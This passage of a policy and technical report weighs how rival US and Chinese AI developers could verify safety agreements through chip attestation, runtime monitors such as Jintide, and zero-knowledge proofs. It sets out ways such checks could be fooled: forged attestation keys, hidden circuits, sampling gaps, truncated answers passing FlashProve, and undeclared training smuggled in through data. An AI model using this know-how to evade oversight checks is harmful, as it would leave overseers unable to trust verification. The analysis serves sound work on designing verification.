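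The formula also assumes that the vendor is free to choose, but its government may force its hand. NVIDIA has opposed legislation in Washington before. At the hearing on 3 December, Senator Jim Banks complained that it had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier chip bill of his, and asked why it now supported the new one. The company has come under intense political pressure. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Scott tells Huang that "Allegiance to this country is not negotiable" and asks whether such companies can have America's most sensitive technology without perpetual oversight.

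NVIDIA has responded with organisational changes. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a new compliance chief who will report to Huang and the board, and Martin mentions a new team for national security and global intelligence. These are ordinary steps for a company accused of letting its products reach China, and they aren't evidence that it would forge anything. But they make it harder for a Chinese developer to see NVIDIA as a neutral witness.

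### One chip in two roles

Whether the Chinese developer should accept an American chip depends on what it uses the chip for. The table applies when the prover, whichever developer it is, runs the test on a US-designed chip in its own country.

| Power | Chinese developer as prover | Chinese developer as verifier of the US developer |
|---|---|---|
| Certify a false key | Someone could forge a report that incriminates it | The US developer could present a forged pass |
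| Sign altered firmware | The machine could leak the weights | A genuine machine could sign a false pass |
| Hide a function in the silicon | The chip could leak the weights or shut down | The US developer could trigger a false pass |
| Learn where chips are | The US government could learn the size and use of its clusters | Little harm, but no view of chips inside the United States |
| Revoke keys or refuse service | An honest developer could be unable to prove compliance | Delay while the US developer finds other proof |
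| Judgement | Acceptable with precautions | Not acceptable as the only evidence |

As prover, the Chinese developer mostly fears leaks and shutdown. Because the machine is in its own building, it can reduce both risks by disconnecting the machine, inspecting every output, storing certificates and keeping spares. It can deal with incriminating forgeries by countersigning each report with its own key before handing it over. If the agreement says that only countersigned reports count, nobody else can produce a report that counts.

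The chip's American origin is even an advantage here, because the US developer is the one that needs to trust the report, and its own government has no obvious reason to help a Chinese laboratory forge a passing report. The developer's remaining worry is that Chinese intelligence might steal a signing key from the vendor. It would want to know whether Chinese intelligence services have shown interest in NVIDIA's chips, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee said that Huang, questioned under oath, did not recall, according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026).

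When the Chinese developer becomes the verifier, the prover, the vendor of the same chip and the government that can give orders to both are all on one side. The danger is a false pass. Disconnecting the machine or inspecting its output doesn't help, because a pass is the output the machine is meant to give. Bad firmware or a hidden circuit could produce a false one even in a jointly guarded room.

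The Chinese developer also faces more risk as prover if it sends its model abroad. Suppose it agrees to a test on a rented server in another country and encrypts its weights with the public key in that server's report. If the vendor has certified a false key, someone outside the server may hold the matching private key and be able to decrypt the weights. The developer should therefore send its weights only to a machine that its own people installed and have watched ever since.

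## Whether Chinese developers could accept a US-rooted report, and the reverse

The Chinese government also helps determine whether a Chinese developer could use an American chip to prove its own compliance or rely on one to check a rival. Chinese officials have publicly expressed suspicion of American chips, but what China has bought, licensed and modified over the past two decades is at least as informative.

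### The H20 summons and the purchasing rules

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, an AI chip the company had designed to stay within US export limits. According to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, the regulator demanded that NVIDIA explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents. The Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to resume about two weeks earlier.

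The regulator's notice relied on American sources. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. The official account, China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), cites China's laws on network security, data security and personal information. The notice contained no technical evidence of a backdoor, and NVIDIA denied there was one. Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee of China's industry ministry, also spoke conditionally about what would follow if the chips "really have backdoor risks" (CTILS's *Experts* (2025)).

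Tracking and shutdown threaten whoever uses the chip. The regulator did not raise the possibility of a forged attestation report, so the summons is evidence of what China would fear as a prover, but not much evidence of what it would accept as a verifier. NVIDIA's decision to make its tracking tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds, and the bill in Congress to require tracking, must have strengthened those fears.

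The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the regulator had since told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another NVIDIA chip made for China. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that new data centres with any state funding had to use Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

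A later plan would go further. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a draft five-year programme for a national network of AI data centres in which 80% of the technology would be Chinese. The plan could change, and the 80% share would still leave some room for foreign equipment.

None of this proves that Chinese officials believe the H20 has a backdoor. They also want to build up a domestic chip industry, so they would favour Chinese chips even if they trusted NVIDIA completely. Either way, a Chinese developer that relies on state-funded data centres may need special permission to install even a small American test server there for a compliance scheme. Its government could reasonably allow a few machines without a network connection, because they can't report their location or receive a shutdown command from outside.

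### Foreign designs with Chinese keys

China faced a similar choice in the 2000s over the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small chip on a computer's main board that stores the hashes from a measured boot and signs them. An industry group led by American companies wrote the standard. Because China restricted foreign cryptography, many computers sold there had no working TPM, and in 2007 its cryptography authorities published a specification for a domestic equivalent, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM). The TCM does much the same job with Chinese algorithms, including SM2 for signatures and SM3 for hashes.

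Huawei has since built the TCM into a more active system. Its *Trusted Computing 3.0* describes servers with a control module inside the baseboard management controller, the small computer that manages a server's power. This controller starts before the main processor, so it can measure the start-up firmware before the processor runs anything. While a TPM only records what it measures, Huawei's module can also stop a program, disable a processor core or restart the server if a hash is wrong.

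But China did not entirely reject the international standard. Trusted Computing Group's *Huawei launches open-source Kunpeng Security Libraries project to enable trusted computing* describes Huawei software that uses ordinary TPMs and includes an attestation service that issues certificates for the TPMs' keys. The design was apparently acceptable once a Chinese operator could decide whose keys to certify.

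Hygon, a Chinese processor company, made a similar trade with a much more complicated chip. *海光信息（688041）*, a stockbroker's report (Fang, 2025), traces its processors to technology licensed from AMD in 2016. *AMD处理器ZEN一代之国产化海光*, a Chinese engineer's notes (huataihuang), adds that the United States put Hygon on its trade blacklist in 2019, leaving it with AMD's first Zen design. According to the notes, Hygon also replaced the cryptography in AMD's protection for virtual machines with SM2, SM3 and the Chinese data cipher SM4. The notes are an informal source, but Hygon's published certificate-checking code confirms the use of SM2 and SM3.

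Chinese buyers have used a Hygon processor based on a design from the US company AMD, provided that the keys and algorithms were Chinese. AMD could still have hidden a circuit in the design before licensing it, but it lost the easier option of forging attestation reports when Hygon replaced AMD's keys with its own.

### What Jintide's monitor could catch

Jintide processors combine an Intel processor with Chinese chips that monitor it. Tsinghua University in Beijing and Montage Technology, a Chinese chip company, developed them in partnership with Intel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel-Tsinghua Jintide Xeon Processor* (2019). ServeTheHome's *Jintide Security Auditing Platform for Intel Xeon CPUs* calls the result "an auditing mechanism for Intel CPUs".

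The designers started from the premise that nobody can prove a chip to be trustworthy. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Jintide*, therefore check what the processor does while it runs:

1. The monitor records the processor's state at the start of an interval of at least 100 microseconds.
2. Tracing chips record everything that passes between the processor and its memory or attached devices during the interval.
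3. The monitor records the processor's state again at the end.
4. A separate Chinese chip replays the interval according to Intel's published instruction set and compares the results.

In one demonstration, the processor had a hidden instruction that saved an encryption key in a secret register and later handed it to an attacker's program. The replay exposed this because the attacker's program ended up with a key that the published instructions could not have given it. Liu and colleagues concede that no general set of rules would detect every attack.

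Recording slows the machine down, so the monitor takes only occasional samples. The first three columns below come from Liu and colleagues, who measured some of the values and calculated others. The last column is the number of separate misdeeds needed for a 95% chance that the monitor catches at least one.

| Time between samples | Performance lost | Chance of catching one misdeed | Misdeeds needed for a 95% chance |
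|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.98% | 0.002% | About 150,000 |
| 5 seconds | 4.02% | 0.004% | About 75,000 |
| 1 second | 8.16% | 0.02% | About 15,000 |
| 0.5 seconds | 15.42% | 0.04% | About 7,500 |
| 0.1 seconds | 22.71% | 0.2% | About 1,500 |

These odds improve for a government with many servers. If 300,000 machines each take a sample every ten seconds, and the same hidden function acts once on every machine, the chance that at least one machine catches it is 99.8%. Jintide therefore makes mass surveillance through Intel chips risky.

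A monitor that samples a processor's calculations and replays them is nearly useless against a single forged verdict. A US developer would need only one false pass for its flagship model, and a monitor sampling once a second would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of catching it. The developers could order a sample at the moment of signing, but the monitor can't replay a calculation that depends on a key hidden in the processor. And if Intel certified a false key, someone could forge the report on a laptop that has no monitor.

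The monitor also conflicts with confidential computing. With Intel's TDX switched on, a tracing chip on the memory modules would see only ciphertext. To replay the computation, the monitor would need the key, which would also let it read the model's weights. Even without the key, it would occupy the same position as the devices that intercepted memory traffic in the TEE.fail attack. A US developer would be right to object to a Chinese-designed recorder there.

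Jintide is still on sale. Tom's Hardware's *China gets Intel Xeon 6P Granite Rapids CPUs repackaged with added security* reports a sixth generation based on Intel's Xeon 6 processors and says the likely customers are in government, healthcare and finance. This is good evidence that some Chinese users in sensitive sectors will accept an American processor with added Chinese controls, but not that they would let Intel vouch for a foreign rival.

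### Chinese clouds that sell American protection

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have all sold confidential computing on American processors. When Intel introduced TDX in early 2023, it named Alibaba as one of the first four cloud companies to offer it. Customers of these services accept attestation reports that trace to an American root key, which might suggest that a Chinese AI developer could accept one too.

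A Chinese hospital that rents one of these machines wants to keep the cloud company's staff away from its patients' records, and Intel has no stake in that. The US government might conceivably want the records, but the hospital probably has other computers that are easier to attack. In a compliance test of a US developer, by contrast, the US government may care a lot about the result, and it can give orders to Intel.

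The hospital can also sue the cloud company in a Chinese court, and Chinese regulators can inspect the data centre. If Intel stopped issuing certificates, the hospital could move to another service. A Chinese verifier has no comparable remedy if it accepts a false pass for a dangerous American model.

Chinese cloud companies' commercial use of Intel's attestation is very weak evidence that they would trust Intel when dealing with an American rival, because it would look much the same if they didn't. It does show that Chinese engineers know how to check American attestation reports, which will save time if Chinese and American developers agree on a scheme.

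The cloud companies also have a domestic alternative. Alibaba Cloud Developer's *How HaiGuang CSV Powers Secure Confidential Containers in Longxi 8.4* announced that a Linux system from a Chinese open-source community supports Hygon's protection, which includes encryption, measured start-up and remote attestation. It would be more revealing if a Chinese bank or ministry, free to use either, chose Intel over Hygon for data that the US government wanted.

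### Reports rooted in Hygon's chips

Hygon's attestation closely resembles the older AMD system it is based on. The Hygon Root Key certifies a signing key, which certifies a key for each chip. The chip's key certifies a platform key, which signs the report. Each certificate carries an SM2 signature over an SM3 hash. SM2 uses elliptic curves, as do the signatures on Intel's reports. SM2 and SM3 are both public, so a US developer can check the signatures with OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library that Hygon's own code calls.

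According to Docs.rs' *Module certs*, the root certificate comes from Hygon's server, and the code includes a copy. The US developer could therefore verify Hygon's signatures without contacting that server each time. It would still have to trust Hygon to certify only real chips, just as the Chinese developer has to trust AMD or Intel.

The list of keys also includes one for an "Owner Certificate Authority". In AMD's original design, this let the machine's owner sign the platform key alongside the vendor. Two developers could use such a key to mark the machines they had installed together, and reject any others that Hygon certified. This would stop Hygon from passing off a nonexistent processor as one of theirs, but not from secretly altering the firmware of a marked one.

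The report also depends on the software that requests it. *Support attestation in Hygon CSV3 Guest* (wojiaohanliyang, 2024), written by a Hygon engineer, explains that under the company's third-generation protection, Linux inside the virtual machine requests its report through a "secure call". The engineer was adding this feature to an open-source Linux kernel, so the US developer can at least read that side of the code.

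Some Chinese users already want a certificate from someone besides Hygon. CNCF (2025), a foundation for open-source cloud software, describes a system in production on Hygon machines that adds a TPM. A third party certifies the TPM's key, and the verifier can then require evidence from both the processor and the TPM. The developers are extending the system to Intel and AMD. Hygon's processor still isolates the virtual machine, so the extra certificate doesn't protect against a hidden function in it. Requiring reports from two rival vendors would be a stricter version of the same idea.

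### Reports rooted in Huawei's chips

Large models need an accelerator, and the most likely Chinese one is Huawei's Ascend. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, from Huawei's Zurich laboratory and ETH Zurich, proposed a protected version in *ASCEND-CC* (2024). They objected that NVIDIA's confidential mode also needs a trusted processor beside the accelerator. Their design requires the verifier to trust only the accelerator.

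Huawei (2025) says that its Ascend chip keeps the weights, users' inputs and intermediate results in memory that the host's administrators can't read, and that the chip produces a report containing its identity and measurements of its software. Huawei combines the Ascend with Kunpeng, its own Arm-based processor, so the two chips have separate hardware roots of trust. Both roots belong to Huawei, so the second adds little protection if Huawei itself can't be trusted.

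Ascend supports DICE, a standard method in which a chip derives keys from its own secret and a hash of the firmware it is about to run. This looks better than AMD's practice of deriving keys from firmware version numbers, because a doctored build would normally get a different key even if it kept the usual version number. The US developer could record the keys for firmware that both sides had examined and refuse all others.

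There is no evidence here that anyone outside Huawei certifies the Ascend keys. A US developer should assume that Huawei does, and ask Huawei the same questions about copies of keys that it would ask NVIDIA.

Huawei has published more detail on Kunpeng in *Remote Attestation*. In the procedure it describes, the verifier sends a hash of the machine's public key to an attestation server, which returns the certificate chain and the hashes that an acceptable platform should report. The user separately computes the expected hash of the virtual machine from the files used to create it. Whoever controls the server can therefore approve a false key and false platform software, but can't change the hash the user computed.

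A US developer should not use that server during a test. The developer could obtain the certificates and platform hashes beforehand, review the platform's code if Huawei allows it, and store the results. According to Huawei's *Obtaining the Remote Attestation Report*, the virtual machine itself returns a certificate for the device along with the report when given a random 64-byte challenge.

The older Kunpeng system, which protects single programs, has an optional setting that rivals should avoid. Huawei's *Remote Attestation of TAs* explains that the protected operating system normally generates a signing key, which a key held in the processor then certifies. Under the optional setting, an attestation server supplies the signing key and uses group signatures, which show that some member of a group signed the report but not which one. The server may then be able to keep a copy of the key,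 and the verifier cannot tell which machine ran the test.

Huawei Cloud's *Document Signature Verification* (2025) states that the cloud's own certificate system signs the reports from its QingTian enclaves, which are small protected machines attached to a customer's server. A customer would therefore have to trust Huawei as the chip designer, the host and the company vouching for the software. That could be adequate for a Chinese bank, but an American verifier should insist on a server that its own staff have watched since delivery.

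### What a US developer would have to accept

If a Chinese developer proves its compliance on a Hygon or Huawei chip, the US verifier has the same problem that a Chinese verifier has with Intel or NVIDIA. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. Rules in force since September 2021 also require makers of network products to report newly discovered vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days. The Chinese government may therefore know how to break a chip before the US verifier knows that the chip needs a patch.

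The US developer would also have less outside research to rely on. Academics have spent years attacking Intel's and AMD's protected hardware and publishing what they found. Far fewer have had the opportunity or motive to attack Hygon's and Huawei's, so a short list of known flaws in a Chinese chip is more likely to reflect less scrutiny than better security.

Independent evaluation is possible, however. Huawei says that Ascend's start-up firmware and some related software have passed level 4 and 5 security evaluations under the Common Criteria, an international standard. Separately, sec-certs lists a Dutch certificate for a Huawei security module's management firmware, evaluated by the European laboratory SGS Brightsight. At these levels, a laboratory examines design documents and at least some source code under a confidentiality agreement. So Huawei has already let a European laboratory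 examine the kind of security code that an American rival would want examined.

Such a certificate covers a particular version of a particular component. It doesn't show that every chip on sale matches the design, or what Huawei's certificate authority might sign next year. An American verifier could treat it as a reason to start discussing a Chinese root, but not to accept one alone.

American law may be the more immediate obstacle. Hygon and Huawei are both on the US trade blacklist, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using certain Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export rules. A US developer that wanted to install an Ascend server to verify a safety agreement, or even help test one in China, would first need written permission to avoid breaking the law.

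### Computing that US-rooted reports won't cover

Even if every Chinese developer trusted NVIDIA, American attestation would cover a shrinking share of Chinese AI work, because no American vendor can certify the key in a Huawei Ascend chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress* describes the spread of large Ascend clusters and growing use by domestic developers as China tries to replace Western hardware.

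How much this matters depends on what the developers promise each other. If they agreed only to test models before release, the Chinese developer could train its model on Ascend and copy it to a small NVIDIA server for the test. Its engineers would have to adapt the model's code, and both sides would have to allow for small numerical differences between the chips, but this would be feasible for an occasional test.

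A limit on training is much harder to check this way. Suppose the Chinese developer has 10,000 accelerators, of which 6,000 are Ascend chips, and each runs at 40% of its peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. The Ascend chips, which the US-rooted reports don't cover, would perform 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second and could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in under five days. Even perfect reports from the other 4,000 chips wouldn't help detect this. The US verifier would need reports rooted in Huawei's chips, or other evidence such as power measurements.

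New US restrictions widen the gap by pushing Chinese developers away from machines that could have produced US-rooted reports. In November 2026 the Trump administration issued rules that restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries, and Alibaba warned that they could affect its data-centre plans abroad, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). A week later, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that sellers of NVIDIA chips were refusing to supply cloud companies that rented any capacity to Chinese firms.

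Smuggled chips create a different gap, because they can produce valid reports that their owner can't share without risking exposure. An attestation report normally identifies the chip through its certificate. If the Chinese developer sent the report to NVIDIA's appraisal service, NVIDIA could compare the chip's identity with its sales records. Appraising the report without NVIDIA wouldn't remove the risk, because the American verifier would still see the chip's identity and might have to pass it on to the US government.

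The Chinese developer would probably leave those chips out of its declaration, even if it used them only for permitted work. A US verifier that later found them might conclude that the developer had broken the safety agreement, when it may only have broken American export rules, which it never promised to follow.

Group signatures could in principle show that a chip was genuine without identifying it. This would seriously weaken verification, since the verifier could no longer exclude one compromised chip or easily tell whether two reports came from the same machine. A promise not to use attestation data for export enforcement would be simpler, but the US government would have to make it, and Congress is moving in the opposite direction. More realistically, the Chinese developer could use a few lawfully bought chips for the tests, and inspectors could estimate the rest of its computing from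 power use without recording serial numbers.

### Terms on which each side could accept the other's chips

For a test of one model, each developer could prove its compliance on chips from the other's country. Each verifier would then rely on a vendor under its own government, and the two developers would not have to agree on a single trustworthy country.

| Prover | Chip's country | The rival's main worry | Could the rival accept the report? |
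|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer | United States | A signing key stolen from the vendor | Yes, if it has watched the server |
| US developer | China | A signing key stolen from the vendor | Yes, if it has watched the server |
| US developer | United States | A false pass, with the vendor's help | Only with independent evidence |
| Chinese developer | China | A false pass, with the vendor's help | Only with independent evidence |

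In the top two rows, the prover faces most of the danger because its weights would be on a chip from its rival's country, so the test should be run in a jointly guarded room in the prover's own country. To protect the prover from a false "fail", the agreement could let it repeat a failed test on a second server and have both sides open the sealed answers if the results differed.

The Chinese half of this exchange would be easier to arrange, because Chinese companies already use NVIDIA's chips and know its software. The Chinese government would have to exempt the test server from its purchasing rules, and the US government would have to allow the sale of the server and its replacement parts. Both governments would have to agree that if the vendor withdraws a certificate, that alone isn't evidence of cheating.

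The American half needs more work because the US developer would have to adapt its software to Huawei's Ascend chips, get permission to use them and satisfy itself that they couldn't leak the weights. It might reasonably refuse to put its best model on them. In that case, the Chinese developer should accept an American-rooted report only if it can also check the result without relying on an American vendor.

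## Using a zero-knowledge proof instead of trusting a chip

With a zero-knowledge proof, the Chinese developer could check the US developer's test result on its own computer, using software it wrote itself, whatever chip the test ran on. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed such proofs for benchmark scores when the technique worked only on small models. In June 2026 Gloria Z still put the slowdown at several orders of magnitude. Two systems published in November 2026 have brought it below a factor of 100, which is low enough for a safety test but not for every answer a company sells.

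### Committing first and choosing the questions afterwards

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe a procedure that suits the two developers well:

1. The Chinese developer states how it will score the model and which scores count as a pass. The US developer turns the model's architecture and the scoring rule into a fixed set of equations.
2. The US developer publishes a commitment to its weights.
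3. Only then does the Chinese developer send the test questions.
4. The US developer runs the model on its own machines and reports the score, with a proof that the committed weights produce it.
5. The Chinese developer checks the proof and accepts the model if the score is in the agreed range.

This order stops the US developer from training the model on the questions before the test. But the US developer has to run the model itself, so it sees the questions, which protected hardware could have hidden. The Chinese developer can therefore use each question only once, and needs new questions if the model fails and the US developer commits to a retrained version.

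The procedure also requires the verifier to know the model's architecture. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to hide details such as the number of layers, but the current version fixes a model's rough dimensions and leaves hiding the type of architecture to future work. Until someone solves this, the US developer would have to tell its rival more about its model than it would with an attestation report.

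Proof systems use a *polynomial commitment* to the weights rather than an ordinary hash, because a hash gives no convenient way to prove facts about the numbers inside. The US developer can later reveal a weighted sum of the committed numbers, using coefficients that the verifier chooses, and prove that the sum is correct.

### Checking one multiplication with random numbers

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying tables of weights by lists of numbers. Take a table W with rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and the input x = (5, 6). The correct output is

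Wx = (2×5 + 1×6, 3×5 + 4×6) = (16, 39)

Proof systems keep only the remainder after dividing by a prime number p. Let p be 101, and suppose the US developer falsely claims that the output is y = (16, 40). The Chinese developer picks two random numbers from 0 to 100, say r = (7, 10), and compares two sums:

r · y = 7×16 + 10×40 = 512, which leaves remainder 7

(rW) · x = 44×5 + 47×6 = 502, which leaves remainder 98

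The remainders differ, so the claim is false. With the true output, both would be 98. The false output adds exactly the second random number to the first sum, so it passes only if that number is 0, which has probability 1/101. For a table of any size, a false output passes one such check with probability 1/p, and k independent checks with probability 1/pᵏ.

The US developer has to fix its answer before it learns r. To avoid a live exchange, most systems compute r by hashing everything the prover has committed to, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transform. A cheating prover could then keep changing its commitments until it got a lucky r, so the chance of a false pass on each attempt must be tiny. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) calculates this chance as 2⁻¹⁰³ for a new proof system. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, a cheating prover would have about one chance in 550 billion of passing.

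In the example, the Chinese developer knew W. When W is secret, the *sumcheck protocol* lets the US developer do the second calculation and prove that it is correct. In each round, the verifier supplies a random number and the two sides replace the sum with one half as long, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. The last claim is about a single weighted sum of the entries in W, and the US developer reveals that sum from its commitment. A zero-knowledge system also masks the intermediate numbers so that the verifier can't learn anything about the weights from them.

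Some operations, such as rounding, are hard to express as multiplication. For these, the prover usually shows that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

### FlashProve and Sable

Early systems were slow. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) lists one that took 88 seconds to prove a single result from an image-recognition network with 15 million parameters. It lists another, zkPyTorch, that took 150 seconds per token for a language model with 8 billion parameters. In 2024, zkLLM became the first system to handle 13 billion parameters.

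Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements to pace AI development. The table's figures for FlashProve come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and those for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

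| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on one H100, in batches | 18.8 MB | 21 seconds on one processor thread | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor | 141 MB | 19 seconds on one processor core | No |

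Llama 4 Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, so it uses only some of its parameters (about 17 billion) for each token. FlashProve took about 72 times as much time per graphics processor as ordinary running, or 94 times at the heaviest load. Sable took 41 to 50 times as long as ordinary running, but Solberg's baseline was Sable's own integer version of the model, so the figures don't show which system is more efficient.

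Neither system fully meets the two developers' needs. Solberg explains that a FlashProve proof normally checks only one token, the most likely next one. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve also accepts truncated replies, so in a safety test the US developer could cut off a dangerous answer after a harmless first sentence and still have a valid proof. The scoring rule should therefore fail any answer that doesn't end with the model's own stop signal.

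Sable proves the whole reply, including where it stops and any random choices among tokens. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model. Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public.

Adding secrecy to Sable may take fairly little extra computation. VEIL, a tool from the proof company Succinct, adds zero knowledge to proof systems of Sable's general kind and makes proving only about 3% slower, but nobody has yet reported combining it with Sable. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how an AI model formalised VEIL's main theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

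The system Liang and colleagues propose matches the developers' procedure best but is the least complete. They report that proving takes 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, and that checking takes less than half a second. Those times cover the main operations, which they measured separately, and not a finished proof of a whole test.

### What a frontier-scale test would cost

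Suppose the test has 10,000 questions, each 1,024 tokens long including the answer. At FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens per second, one H100 would take about 26 hours to prove all of it. Frontier developers don't publish the size of their models, so the other rows assume ten times as many active parameters and a tenth of the speed. The rental price of $3 an hour is also an assumption, slightly above the price implied by Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token proof.

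| Test of 10,000 questions | Graphics-processor hours | Cost of proving every answer | Cost of proving 300 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens each | 26 | $78 | $2 |
| Ten times larger, 1,024 tokens each | 259 | $780 | $23 |
| Ten times larger, 50,000 tokens each | 12,600 | $38,000 | $1,100 |

The last row's estimate for models that reason at length before answering is probably too low. The *attention* step compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the length. According to Solberg, attention takes about half of Sable's work at 16,384 tokens. Extending that to 50,000 tokens would raise the row's total to about four times its current figure, or $150,000. No one has yet proved a reply that long with either system. Still, a developer that spends $100 million on training could afford such a proof.

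Proving only a random selection of answers saves much more than a faster graphics processor would. The US developer would commit to a mark for each of the 10,000 answers, and the Chinese developer would then choose which marks the US developer had to prove. As with spot checks of declared computing, 300 proofs would probably expose a 1% rate of false marks. Checking them would take less than two hours on one processor thread, compared with 58 hours for all 10,000.

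How many proofs the Chinese developer needs depends on how close the model is to the limit. Suppose the agreement allows 1% dangerous answers. If the model gives 3%, its developer has to falsify 2% of the marks to pass, and 149 proofs would probably expose that. If the model gives 1.1%, its developer has to falsify only 0.1%, and it would take nearly 3,000 proofs to have the same chance of exposing that.

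Song's FlashProve-Next instead checks a random sample of pieces of the computation behind a single reply. The standard setting checks 315 pieces in three groups and has a tolerance of just under 50%, so a provider could replace almost half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering the tolerance to 10% requires checking 2,073 pieces, which takes 6.6 times as much proving.

That may be good enough to catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, which is Song's main concern. It is a poor fit for a safety test, where a few tokens can determine whether a model refuses a request or gives harmful instructions. The prototype also took 450 seconds of graphics-processor time on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so proofs still require a lot of computation even with sampling. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a much faster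 method, which commits to a computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals one random path through the network. But the proof contains the weights along that path, so rivals couldn't use it repeatedly on a model whose weights must stay secret. The two developers would do better to sample whole answers and demand a full zero-knowledge proof of each.

### Proving how a model was trained

An agreement limiting training would require proof of how a model's weights were produced. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that this is much harder than proving an answer because training takes a long time, often involves randomness, and builds each step on the one before. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system, Kaizen, that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image-recognition network. At that speed, a million steps would take more than 28 years to prove. Liang and colleagues'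 system avoids this problem by proving only how well the finished model scores.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, is more practical to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving each step takes 17 to 31 seconds with a method that keeps the original weights unchanged and trains small tables added to them. At 17 seconds per step, 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours to prove, and a laptop could check the combined proof in 0.13 seconds.

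*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to verify a full training run. Before the run starts, the developer publishes hashes of its data, architecture and initial weights. During the run, the developer's machines hash selected intermediate results at every step, and a device on the network cables hashes the messages between machines. The auditor later picks steps at random. The developer repeats those steps and proves that the results match the hashes from both the machines and the network device.

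Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run, not counting the cost of generating the proofs. An earlier estimate they cite put the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times, which would bring the cost of the same run to $50 trillion. Nobody has built the system, and the researchers expect a proof of concept to take about three years. They list 13 unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts or reinforcement learning, both of which frontier developers rely on heavily.

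The zero-knowledge approach also needs trusted hardware, because a developer that supplied every hash itself could invent a consistent set for a training run that never took place. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore propose that the auditor install its own passive device on the cables. This device is far simpler than an AI chip, and the Chinese developer could build one without help from NVIDIA or Intel. But the US developer would have to let a rival's equipment read traffic containing its model, and would want to guard that equipment closely. The researchers' alternative is a network card that attests to its own firmware, which requires trusting the vendor's keys again.

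### Why no proof can rule out undeclared training

Like an attestation report, a zero-knowledge proof can't rule out undisclosed training. It shows only that certain numbers satisfy certain equations. If the US developer also trained a model B in secret, no number from B would enter the equations for model A, so showing that the developer has disclosed all its training still requires physical evidence. Song similarly notes that a proof about a reply shows that the provider has a record of the right computation, but not which machine performed it.

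A proof of training that starts from random weights and ends at the committed model could still show something narrower, that nobody has secretly given that model extra training steps. But hidden work could get in through the data. The US developer could secretly train model B, have it write millions of worked answers, and declare those answers as training data for model A. Model A would then pick up some of B's abilities even though all of its own training steps were declared.

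### What the developers would still have to trust

The Chinese developer would depend on the program that checks the proof, because a fault there could mislead the developer into accepting a false score, but it can write that program itself. The US developer would depend on the program that generates the proof. A fault there could leak the weights, but the US developer controls the program and can inspect everything it sends out. Neither developer has to trust a vendor's certificate, which is the main advantage of a proof over an attestation report.

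FlashProve has two published checking programs. One is written in Lean and is guaranteed to accept only statements covered by the security theorem. The two programs agreed on every test proof, but Pogorelec reports that Anthropic still doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. A Chinese developer would have to read the Lean statements by hand, and would be wise to have its own engineers write a third checker from the specification.

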